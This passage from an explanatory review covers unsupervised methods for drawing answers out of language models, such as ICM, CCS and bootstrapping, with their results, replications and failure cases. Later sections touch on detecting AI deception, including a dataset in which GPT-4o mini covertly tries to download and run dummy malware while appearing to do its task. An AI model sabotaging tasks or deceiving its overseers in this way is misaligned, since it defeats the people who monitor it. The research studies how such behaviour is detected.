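The labels False, True, True, False contain no contradiction, but they fit no single idea of harmlessness, so the model predicts them badly. The labels True, False, True, False fit one idea, harmfulness, but they score lower because the statements contain the word "harmless" and the model's predictions reflect that word's meaning. This lets ICM identify which label means "true", which the CCS loss cannot do.

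Labelling every claim True gives the highest mutual predictability. Language models tend to continue patterns, so after three claims labelled True, the model predicts another True almost regardless of the next claim's content. This useless labelling would score highest overall if the formula did not also subtract points for contradictions. It loses four points because it contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both orders.

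However, the penalty is fairly weak. If the model gave each label in the uniform set a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.96, the set would score −8.0 and win despite its contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U still left many contradictory labels, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

### Searching for the labels

With 2,560 claims, there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM looks for a good one with a method based on simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on so that it doesn't get stuck. The search works as follows:

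1. Pick eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Sample a claim, which may or may not already have a label. An unlabelled claim that shares a logical rule with a labelled one is about 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and choose the one with the highest U.
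5. Compare the new set's score with the old one's. If U has risen, keep the new set. If it has changed by some Δ that is zero or negative, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature.
6. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels. In some experiments, they instead prompt the model with as many of the labelled claims as would fit.

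Wen and colleagues give an example of the repair step. Suppose "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" are both labeled True, and the search now labels "5 + 5 = 10" True as well. The two answers to 5 + 5 contradict each other. Keeping the old answer and rejecting the new one scores −8.3, while the reverse scores −0.3, so the algorithm changes the old label to False. Because the algorithm makes this repair before deciding whether to accept the new label, a correct new label can replace a wrong old one that contradicts it.

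In this example the set scored −0.2 before the search added the new claim, so −0.3 is slightly worse, and whether the search accepts it depends on the temperature. In round n the temperature is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a floor of 0.01. At the start it is 10, and the search accepts a two-point drop in the score 82% of the time. After 2,560 rounds it is about 1.1, and the search accepts the same drop about 17% of the time.

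Adding a claim adds another negative term to P(D), which usually lowers U unless the claim makes the existing labels easier to predict. This is why a large α can make the search reject new labels too often. Wen and colleagues found that a large α usually gave better labels, but they sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 based only on how slow the search was, without looking at any correct answers.

The number of random labels at the start also matters. With none, the model has no examples of the task, and its accuracy is close to chance. Labelling every claim at the start, whether at random or with the model's zero-shot answers, often trapped the search in a bad solution. With eight random labels at the start, the search needed two to four rounds per claim on average.

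### Results on benchmarks

The benchmark experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for misconceptions and chatbot replies. The mathematics task, based on GSM8K, was to judge solutions to arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and the chatbot task, based on Alpaca, was to judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Each task had between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples.

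| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Benchmark or human labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (golden) | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% |

On the two tasks with golden labels (the benchmark's own correct answers), ICM came within about one percentage point of training on those labels. On Alpaca it did better than training on human labels, but these were noisy and so easier to beat. Each training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. The result therefore doesn't show how close 68% is to the best the model could do.

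The GPT-4o column shows whether a stronger commercial model could have labelled the data as well. GPT-4o labelled each example ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the majority answer. GPT-4o is larger than the Llama models and was trained extensively on human feedback, yet ICM was more accurate on every task. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as the human ones. Wen and colleagues think this may be because the human data GPT-4o was trained on limits its judgement of helpfulness.

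CCS did much worse than ICM, even though the researchers used the correct answers to pick its best layer and the better of its two directions. But some of the gap in the table could come from fine-tuning rather than from better labels, because CCS trains a linear probe while ICM fine-tunes the whole model. Fine-tuning had also outperformed probes in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

How well ICM works also seems to depend on how capable the model is. On TruthfulQA, the 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with ICM than with golden labels, while the 70-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both. This would be expected if ICM brings out knowledge the model already has instead of adding it, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

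### Ruling out simpler explanations

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those from real labels, so they repeated the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed to check that none had leaked in. A co-author reproduced the findings with separate code on another base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks rule out an obvious bug, but something else in the data could still reveal the answers, as later replications found in TruthfulQA.

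They also considered whether Llama had seen the benchmarks during its original training. They think this is less of a worry because its zero-shot accuracy was close to chance and they had rewritten two of the benchmarks as True-or-False tasks. The zero-shot scores are weak evidence, though, because a model could have memorized the answers and still fail to use them in an unfamiliar format until it saw some examples.

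To test whether any mostly correct labels would work as well as ICM's, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Llama did substantially better with ICM's labels in its prompt than with these. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, so that even the wrong ones point to the concept it is using.

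OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments found the opposite pattern: students learned more from labels with random mistakes than from labels with their supervisor's mistakes. The results differ because a small supervisor's mistakes taught the student a pattern it did not already have, whereas ICM's mistakes come from the student itself. Training on its own mistakes probably does little to confuse the model, but it also does nothing to correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

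Another worry was that the eight random labels might all be wrong. The researchers tested this case on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model, and accuracy fell only moderately. They attribute this to the search's ability to change early labels. The wording of the claims probably helps too, since labels that reverse the meaning of "true" will tend to conflict with what the model has learned about the word.

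Removing the consistency rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave everything the same label. Across tasks, the best results without the rules were often as good as with them, but the results varied more. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success and that the rules mainly prevent the search from collapsing to a single label. Researchers who later ran replications have disputed the importance of mutual predictability.

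### A task that people do badly, and one the model cannot guess

The benchmarks use questions that people can answer. To test ICM where people are poor supervisors, the researchers paired blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. The bloggers had reported their gender, so the right answers were known. Five hired annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, were right 60% of the time on a sample of 100 test pairs.

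ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for golden labels and 77.0% for labels from GPT-4o. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels, which were only 53.8% accurate on the training pairs, did not bring out its full ability.

Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to the problem that motivates the research, in which human labels limit a model's performance. It is still far from a case where the model knows something no person does. A language model's training text contains far more writing by people who mention their gender than any annotator has read, so the model could have learned the connection between writing and gender from human sources.

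Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and they always labeled that one as the better poem. The instructions asked only which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than chance.

The failure is unsurprising, because no one could have guessed this preference from the task. But it shows that the labels in ordinary training convey what developers want, as well as bringing out what the model knows. With ICM, developers can convey what they want only through the wording of the task. A more realistic case would be a company with its own definition of a harmful reply, which the model might replace with a more common one.

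### Training an assistant

The researchers also tried ICM in the kind of training that produces commercial chatbots. They trained a reward model on labels from ICM instead of the human preferences used in RLHF. Wen and colleagues' 2025 post about this experiment describes an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while a later version of the paper describes one based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

For the Haiku assistant, the researchers took nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data used to train the public Claude 3.5 Haiku and discarded the human labels. ICM labelled 6,000 of them, guided only by the question "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?". A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest, and the final reward model learned from the full set. It used the older Claude 3 Haiku, which the researchers call an oversight.

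The reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. The researchers then trained an assistant with each, using 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The reward model behind the public Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated replies from the assistant trained without human labels higher in 60% of side-by-side comparisons.

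The judge was a reward model, so the comparison does not show that people would agree. The training was also much shorter than a commercial run. The public Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained for longer on more data, beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. ICM replaced the labels, but people had still assembled the requests and replies.

The original search could not handle much commercial data, because every labelled example had to fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore developed a version that measures mutual predictability by fine-tuning. The model first labels all the data. The researchers then divide the data into groups, train a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and use that copy to relabel the remaining group. They repeat this for every group, over several rounds. When labels contradict each other, the method keeps the one the model is most confident about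 and changes the others to fit.

This version no longer computes U or uses a temperature. It also starts with the model's own labels for everything, a starting point that often trapped the original search. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about the original algorithm.

The researchers used the method to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant on 5,000 preference pairs and 250,000 episodes, with the reward model for Claude 4 Opus as the judge. On average, this assistant matched one trained on production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

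Results for the reward models were also mixed. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs slightly outperformed training on 5,000 human labels. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM did worse than human labels on average. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on mathematics, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

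Wen and colleagues point out that ICM cannot teach a model anything it doesn't already know, while good labels can. They expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks. So far, though, the comparison has shifted in favour of human labels with the move from Haiku to Sonnet.

ICM had a clear advantage when human labels were scarce. Using 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. This matters for tasks where expert judgement is expensive, because unlabelled examples usually cost much less to collect.

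### Whether mutual predictability answers the salience objection

Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of CCS, that consistency does not single out truth, and present mutual predictability as their solution.

Mutual predictability does exclude many labelings. An arbitrary division of the questions scores badly because a model cannot infer one label from the others if the labels follow no pattern. The CCS loss does not penalize such a division.

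But many patterns other than truth are easy to infer. If a random half of the texts end in "Banana" and have the label True, a base model that sees enough examples will probably predict the remaining labels correctly. The opinions of a character such as Alice may be just as predictable. A labelling based on either could have high mutual predictability, and the rules against contradiction would exclude it only if it broke them. Mutual predictability measures how easily the model learns a concept from labelled examples, which is close to what "salience" means.

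The task description gives ICM an advantage over CCS. ICM asks the model directly about the words "true" and "helpful", while CCS cannot use their meaning when it chooses between directions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one person who tried to replicate the work reported that these words and the consistency rules seemed to matter more than mutual predictability.

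The same commenter ran the method on everyday moral dilemmas and regularly asked the model to explain its labels. The model eventually described one group as restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other as assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. The commenter compared this with PCA, which also looks for a major source of variation. A model's explanation of its own labels may be inaccurate, but the example suggests that when the task leaves the intended concept open, ICM produces labels the model finds coherent, which need not separate right from wrong.

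*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation with a mathematical account. It defines the coherence of a set of answers almost as ICM defines mutual predictability, except that the model predicts each answer from the earlier ones instead of from all the others. The log-probabilities of these predictions add up to the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole set. Maximizing coherence therefore means finding the combination of answers with the highest joint probability under the model.

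In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Of the other 70%, who never use mayonnaise, half put mustard on burgers and half put ketchup on fries, and the two choices are independent. Mustard is the most popular choice for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is the most popular for fries, also at 35%. But only 17.5% of people choose both, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Answering the questions together therefore gives a different result from answering them one at a time.

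It also shows that coherence draws on the model's expectations of how people behave, which is why it selects mayonnaise. Similarly, if a model expects a set of answers to contain a familiar group of misconceptions, the most coherent labels may include them. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* raises this concern about simpler unsupervised methods, which may fail when widely held beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

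Qiu and colleagues conclude that the "supervision" in such methods comes from what the model learned in pretraining. They prove that coherence with a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee in a certain family of methods, if the model is the best available approximation to the process that generates the right answers. This theorem covers learning from a few correct labels plus unlabelled examples. For learning with no labels, as in ICM, they have only a conjecture about when the same reasoning applies. They also found ICM's two-way version of the score too difficult to analyse fully.

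### Better answers, hidden beliefs and lies

ICM's results are mainly evidence that the method gets better answers from a base model. Llama's accuracy rose from near chance to 77% on mathematics and 91% on misconceptions, and the assistant scored higher for usefulness on the reward model used to evaluate it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply the method to moral judgements with the same goal in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

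In a weak sense, ICM also recovers unstated knowledge, since the models clearly held information that a zero-shot prompt failed to bring out. The likely reason is that the prompt leaves unclear what kind of text a base model is supposed to continue. This is a different problem from getting the truth out of a model whose statements contradict its beliefs. The experiments also don't separate the model's own view from its prediction of what a well-informed person would say. For this reason, Burns excluded simply asking a base model from his strict sense of "unsupervised" in 2022, and ICM gets every label that way.

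The experiments provide no evidence about lying, because none of the models had a reason to deceive. ICM may also be unreliable for detecting deception, since it takes its labels from the model's outputs. A model that lied consistently could produce labels that were mutually predictable and free of contradictions.

Another commenter on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* thought the work was related to the ELK problem in average cases, where a method has to draw out a model's true belief without correct labels. The commenter's excitement about it as a practical solution would depend on tests in which an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

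## What explains the gains from self-generated labels

ICM combines several techniques, so its scores alone don't show which of them matter. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the parts separately on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Much simpler methods recovered most of the gain, and a couple of examples with random labels recovered at least half of it on the three main benchmarks.

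The researchers listed five features of ICM that could explain its results. ICM starts from a few examples with random labels, uses labels it has already chosen as examples when choosing new ones (bootstrapping), may settle easy claims first because of its rule for rejecting labels, removes contradictions, and searches for labels that predict each other (mutual predictability). The researchers built methods that need little compute from the first four features and left out mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider the most important.

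Each method was used for both prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, the model judges new claims using the labelled claims as worked examples. In fine-tuning, the model labels 512 claims and trains on them, and the updated model labels the next 512. After three passes through the training set, it judges the test claims without examples. The scores below are the share of the gap between the untrained model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with golden labels that each method closed.

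| Method | Gap recovered in prompting | Gap recovered in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the model trained on predictions it had made with randomly labelled examples in the prompt, not on the random labels themselves.

### What a random label can teach

Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, yet on Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model within a percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. On GSM8K, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, while 16 examples with golden labels raised it by about 17 points, to about 68%. On TruthfulQA, random labels added about 13 points.

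The examples probably help by showing a base model what kind of text it is continuing. A single claim followed by "I think this Claim is" could come from many sorts of document. An example or two can make it clear that the text is a list of judged claims and that the next word should be "True" or "False". Shrivastava and colleagues think the examples also make the relevant concept, such as mathematical correctness, more salient. The labels supply no knowledge of the answers, so the model must already have had that knowledge.

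Part of the gap may have come from a formatting mistake. The prompts in the ICM experiments ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so in its training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance from Spain. Its most likely continuations of the zero-shot benchmark prompts were also mostly numbers. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy more, so the original zero-shot baseline was somewhat too low. ICM's scores may also have been too low, since the researchers took them from the original paper, so the comparison between ICM and the simpler methods is not entirely fair.

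Random labels don't always help. On the task of guessing which blogger was a man, they made the model significantly worse than with no examples. On GSM8K, adding more than four did not help. Wen and colleagues had also found that ICM's labels worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with random errors, which is hard to reconcile with the Alpaca result. The number of examples may account for the difference. One random label shows the model the format, but a long list of them may lead it to treat the labels as unrelated to the truth.

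### Bootstrapping, confidence and consistency

Bootstrapping starts with the model's zero-shot labels for a random sample of claims. The researchers put eight of these in each prompt, half labelled True and half False, and had the model label a second sample. They then used the new labels in prompts with 128 examples. On TruthfulQA, each round brought the model closer to its accuracy with golden labels. Accuracy on GSM8K did not improve much until the second round, and Alpaca left little room for improvement. Results were similar when bootstrapping started from predictions made with random labels instead of zero-shot predictions.

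The team also tried keeping only the labels the model was most confident about, 64 of each kind from every 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, because the confident labels there were much more accurate than average. After further rounds, this method was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

Enforcing consistency was more useful. Each pair of Alpaca replies gives two contradictory claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Suppose the model scores the first at 1.2 and the second at 0.8, where anything above zero means True. Judged separately, both claims would be labeled True. The consistent method labels only the higher-scoring claim True, which cancels any general tendency to answer "True". On GSM8K, it labels a solution True if its final answer matches that of the highest-scoring solution and the top score is above zero. It labels every other solution False.

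Fine-tuning on zero-shot labels corrected in this way, without bootstrapping, almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. The researchers applied the rules only to training labels, because someone using the model may have only one answer to check. GSM8K's test set has one right and one wrong solution per problem, so comparing the two would be much easier than judging either alone.

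### Whether mutual predictability is needed

These results show that the explicit search for mutually predictable labels is unnecessary on these datasets. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping can increase it indirectly by choosing each new label as the one to which the model assigns the higher probability given the earlier labels.

The version of ICM used for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant resembles consistent bootstrapping because it repeatedly retrains the model on its own corrected labels. The component study therefore casts more doubt on the original search than on this version.

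Fabien Roger co-wrote both the study and the revised ICM paper. The revision is dated 26 January 2026, three days after the study, which is too soon for it to count as a considered reply. It still describes mutual predictability as the most important term. But in the comments on the post by Wen and colleagues, the researcher who mentored the follow-up work added a note to an enthusiastic early comment, saying they were now "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

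The early comment had reported a promising test on activations. The method looked for consistent labels that a probe trained on some examples could predict on the others. With 100 unlabelled training examples and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it closed nearly all of the gap to a supervised probe on most of the datasets tried. But when Shrivastava and colleagues compared this probe with CCS on a few datasets, CCS did about as well. They think both methods work in much the same way, by finding a division that leaves a wide margin between two groups of activations. On datasets where the difference between true and false is the most prominent one, either method should find it.

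### What happens with more training data

The main experiments used about 2,000 training examples per task. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so the team repeated some of the fine-tuning with about 30,000. Accuracy with golden labels rose by around 10 percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

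The "91–99% of the gap" figure depends on the golden-label score as well as on the unsupervised method. Suppose a model scores 50% untrained, 77% after training on its own labels and 78% after training on golden labels. Its own labels recover 27 of the 28 points, or 96%. If more data raises the golden-label score to 88% and the self-label score stays at 77%, the share falls to 71%, although the unsupervised method is no worse than before.

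Shrivastava and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a model probably learns something new from a large fine-tuning run, while a small one mostly brings out what it can already do. A model's own labels can't supply a skill it lacks. On Alpaca, the model may be learning the annotators' tastes from the extra labels, which it could not work out from the task description alone. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

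The collapse could have a separate cause, since the model was training on labels from a version of itself that kept changing. Producing all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse. However, this approach was significantly worse on small training sets when it used consistent zero-shot labels, and with the other methods tested, the additional data still didn't help. The team did not run ICM on the larger sets, so we don't know whether it would also fall behind there.

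### The attempt to reproduce ICM

The team could not reproduce ICM's results with the code that Wen and colleagues released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly below chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those used for the published results, and other researchers told the team that they had similar trouble.

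Stopping the Alpaca run when accuracy peaked would have given good labels, but finding that peak requires correct labels to check against, which someone using the method as intended doesn't have. They can watch ICM's own score, but it may not peak when accuracy does. The researchers therefore thought it would be unfair to report the best point of each run.

The failed attempt suggests that the original search is fragile, but it does not show that the published results were wrong. One ICM author had reproduced them with separate code on a Claude model, and Alizadeh and colleagues have since applied the algorithm to three benchmarks of moral judgement.

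ICM is also slow. To decide whether to keep a new label, it has to recalculate how well every label follows from the others, which takes one forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) per labelled example. The first example needs one pass, the second needs two, and so on. For 256 examples, the total is at least

1 + 2 + … + 256 = (256 × 257) / 2 = 32,896

Wen and colleagues report that the search needs about two rounds per label on Alpaca, so the real total would be roughly double, even before repairing contradictions. Doubling the dataset to 512 examples would raise the minimum to 131,328, about four times as many. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four high-end H200 AI chips. The compute needed for bootstrapping grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes,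 using prompts with up to 128 examples.

### How the TruthfulQA rule gives away answers

The consistency rule for TruthfulQA turned out to depend on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments required answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. The rule therefore gave the method the correct grouping of each question's answers, without identifying which group was true.

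One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. Four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the rule requires them to share a label. A model may be uncertain about Saint Petersburg but have learned that London hosts the British government. Once it marks London False, the rule makes Saint Petersburg False too. Even a model with no information about these cities could detect that the four answers contradict each other. They can't all be true, so their shared label has to be False. During ICM's search, the model would probably treat a prompt that labels all four True as unlikely, which would lower the score and favour the right label.

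Wen and colleagues checked for leaks by deleting the golden labels from the data, but this would not catch the problem if the data still recorded the groups. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule in their own methods for comparison, so their TruthfulQA results with consistency may also be inflated.

The leak probably explains only part of ICM's 91% on TruthfulQA. Removing the consistency rule made ICM's results there only moderately worse, and applying the rule to zero-shot labels still left them far short of golden labels. GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this leak, because their rules follow from the questions and answers themselves.

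### Self-improvement as coherence optimization

In Qiu and colleagues' coherence theory, simple bootstrapping approximates the search for the most coherent set of answers, and ICM optimizes a close variant. That would explain why one can largely replace the other. Tianyi Qiu, the theory's first author, also worked on the component study.

The theory treats coherence as a measure of simplicity. A set of answers with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to describe to someone who shares the model's expectations. In the earlier example about sauces, mayonnaise on both foods costs 1.74 bits, while mustard with ketchup costs 2.51. Statisticians have long known that a simple rule that fits some known cases is more likely to fit the rest than a complicated one. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this. If a set of answers costs B bits and N randomly chosen questions have correct labels, then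 with probability 1 − δ

|overall accuracy − accuracy on the labelled questions| ≤ √((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

If 1,000 of 2,000 yes-or-no questions are labelled and δ is 5%, a set of answers that takes 20 bits to encode will have an overall accuracy within about 15 percentage points of its accuracy on the labelled questions. Answers with no pattern take about one bit each, or 2,000 bits in total. The bound then exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

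The number of bits depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, so the worst-case guarantee mentioned earlier requires a good model. Qiu and colleagues consider a pretrained model the natural choice because it has learned from the largest and most representative sample available. They caution that their theorem concerns a lower bound on accuracy, and the method that best maximizes this bound may not be the most accurate in practice, especially if the bound is loose. They have not compared coherence with other ways of favouring simple answers.

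All of this assumes some correct labels for the task. The argument for dropping them starts from an identity. Let L be answers the model has already learned and Q be answers to new questions. Then

log P(Q | L) + log P(L) = log P(Q) + log P(L | Q)

The second term on the left is fixed, so choosing the most coherent Q for the trained model also maximizes the right-hand side. The right-hand side is larger when the new answers are coherent on their own and make the known answers easier to predict. The known answers therefore still influence the choice, even though nobody supplies them again. The identity is exact for an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only approximate for a language model, whose predictions can depend on the order of the examples.

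Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable number of new questions, this procedure is equivalent to weighing simplicity against accuracy on the known answers. Their argument uses two approximations they haven't proved, including that training loss is roughly proportional to accuracy times the number of examples. So the case closest to ICM, which has no labels for the task, depends on the conjecture and on how good the pretrained model's expectations are.

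Those expectations can be wrong. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% to the correct answers to a group of questions and 8% to a familiar set of misconceptions. Encoding the correct answers takes 5.6 bits and encoding the misconceptions takes 3.6, so a search for coherence will end with the misconceptions. Enough correct labels could reverse this, but ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues reply to a similar objection about conspiracy theories by saying that most coherent falsehoods conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. This is a reasonable reply for claims that most text contradicts, but not for errors that most text repeats, and they leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the truth.

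Their experiments give the theory some support. In one, a very small model evaluated solutions to hard mathematics problems by GPT-5, which had been instructed to make some of them wrong but convincing. The small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it evaluated each separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much more probable related solutions became when taken together. However, the deception was artificial, and a model trained to deceive might produce false solutions that fit together well.

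A second experiment had a weakness similar to that of the attempted reproduction of ICM. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to other problems as examples. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. The best round of each run averaged 46%, though picking that round after the fact exaggerates the peak somewhat. Even so, the researchers sometimes saw the answers deteriorate from too much optimization, and one of their remedies is to stop early, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

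Shrivastava and colleagues note that they ran their tests under idealized conditions, with roughly balanced answers, an objective truth for every question and no feature more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues later tested the methods without these advantages.

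## Where unsupervised methods fail under realistic conditions

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests of existing methods under three less favourable conditions: data with a feature more salient than truth, training sets in which most answers are the same, and questions with no right answer. The methods did significantly worse than on ordinary benchmarks, and none did reliably well under any of the conditions.

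They compared prompting methods with linear probes on base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prompting methods were zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting with random labels, and bootstrapping. The probes included CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on labelled statements comparing two numbers and then tested on the harder task. No method could use the task's correct answers during training, or any information about what made the dataset difficult.

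The researchers used correct answers in two ways that raise the probes' scores. They read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary arithmetic problems. For each unsupervised probe, they also chose the sign of the direction that gave the higher score, as Burns and colleagues had done.

### When something stands out more than truth

Developers know that language models tend to agree with users, show political bias and judge toxicity by irrelevant cues. They normally correct these tendencies with some labelled examples. Without labels, they can only indicate which feature they want through the wording of the prompt.

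Irrelevant features are easy to miss, as Wen and colleagues found when they gave AI agents the weak-to-strong problem. They had collected code solutions from various language models so that no single model's style would bias the data. The agents grouped the solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct, which none of the researchers had predicted.

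Canavan and colleagues started with GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems from the ICM experiments. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was more correct. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it an irrelevant feature. In one version, they added a statement that a professor had given the same answer. In another, they added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to the solution. In a third, they rewrote the solution in the past or future tense.

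Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation and within 2 with the altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest the opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That would explain the order of these effects, but they did not measure salience separately, so the main evidence that a feature is salient is that it misleads the methods.

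Unlike punctuation, the professor's opinion is also evidence about the correct answer. A professor's answer is usually right, so a model that is unsure of the arithmetic has some reason to believe it. The researchers chose the answer at random, but the model could not know that. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a change in what the model believes, rather than a failure to find out what it believes.

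Cluster normalization, the proposed fix for CCS, helped CCS when the distraction was Alice's opinion, but it did not appreciably help CCS or PCA when the distraction was the professor's opinion.

The results on political statements are harder to dismiss. These tests used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and for political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. Nearly every method's answers still matched the stance labels better when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were some new methods that combine many PCA directions.

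A model with 8 billion parameters has difficulty fact-checking a politician without writing out its reasoning, so missing knowledge probably explains some of the low accuracy on facts. But missing knowledge doesn't explain why the answers followed political stance instead. The combined PCA directions did better, which suggests that the activations contained some usable information about accuracy.

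In a similar test, the researchers asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

These results bear on ICM because ICM and bootstrapping both rely on the wording of the task to pick out the right concept. Bootstrapping followed the question about explicit comments but not the one about factual accuracy. Naming the concept in the prompt evidently helps in some cases, but the method can still pick out a more salient concept instead. Farquhar and colleagues had shown this kind of failure in methods that use activations, and it now appears in prompting too.

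### When nearly every example has the same answer

Many safety applications involve looking for something rare. A developer searching for malicious code, or for cases where an AI system breaks its rules, will mostly have examples of acceptable behaviour and perhaps none of violations.

In theory, this should severely impair CCS and PCA, because normalization removes more of the effect of truth as the answers become more one-sided. In the earlier made-up example, if every claim in the training set is incorrect, every "Yes" text has a value of 4 and every "No" text has a value of −4, so subtracting each group's average leaves zero everywhere. If 1% of the claims are correct, the variance along the truth direction is only 0.16, compared with 4 for balanced data.

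Labels would not solve this. According to the accompanying post, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, normalization gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average, so any linear score also has the same average in both groups. Under a convex loss, such as those usually used to train linear probes, no linear probe can do better than one that gives every text the same score.

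The results on arithmetic only partly matched this reasoning. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with balanced data, as expected. When all the solutions were incorrect, both did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and leave it unexplained. One possible explanation is that a model represents how wrong a solution looks as well as whether it is wrong. Suppose being false shifts a text with an obvious error by −1.5 along the truth direction, and one with a convincing error by −0.5. Removing the average shift leaves −0.5 and +0.5, and a probe could still find the truth direction from that difference. This would explain both results only if correct solutions vary less in how right they look, which nobody has tested.

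Another, more realistic task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands. The commands came from earlier experiments in which GPT-4o mini either tried to complete a task honestly or tried to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task. There were 3,438 sequences of ten commands each, drawn from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

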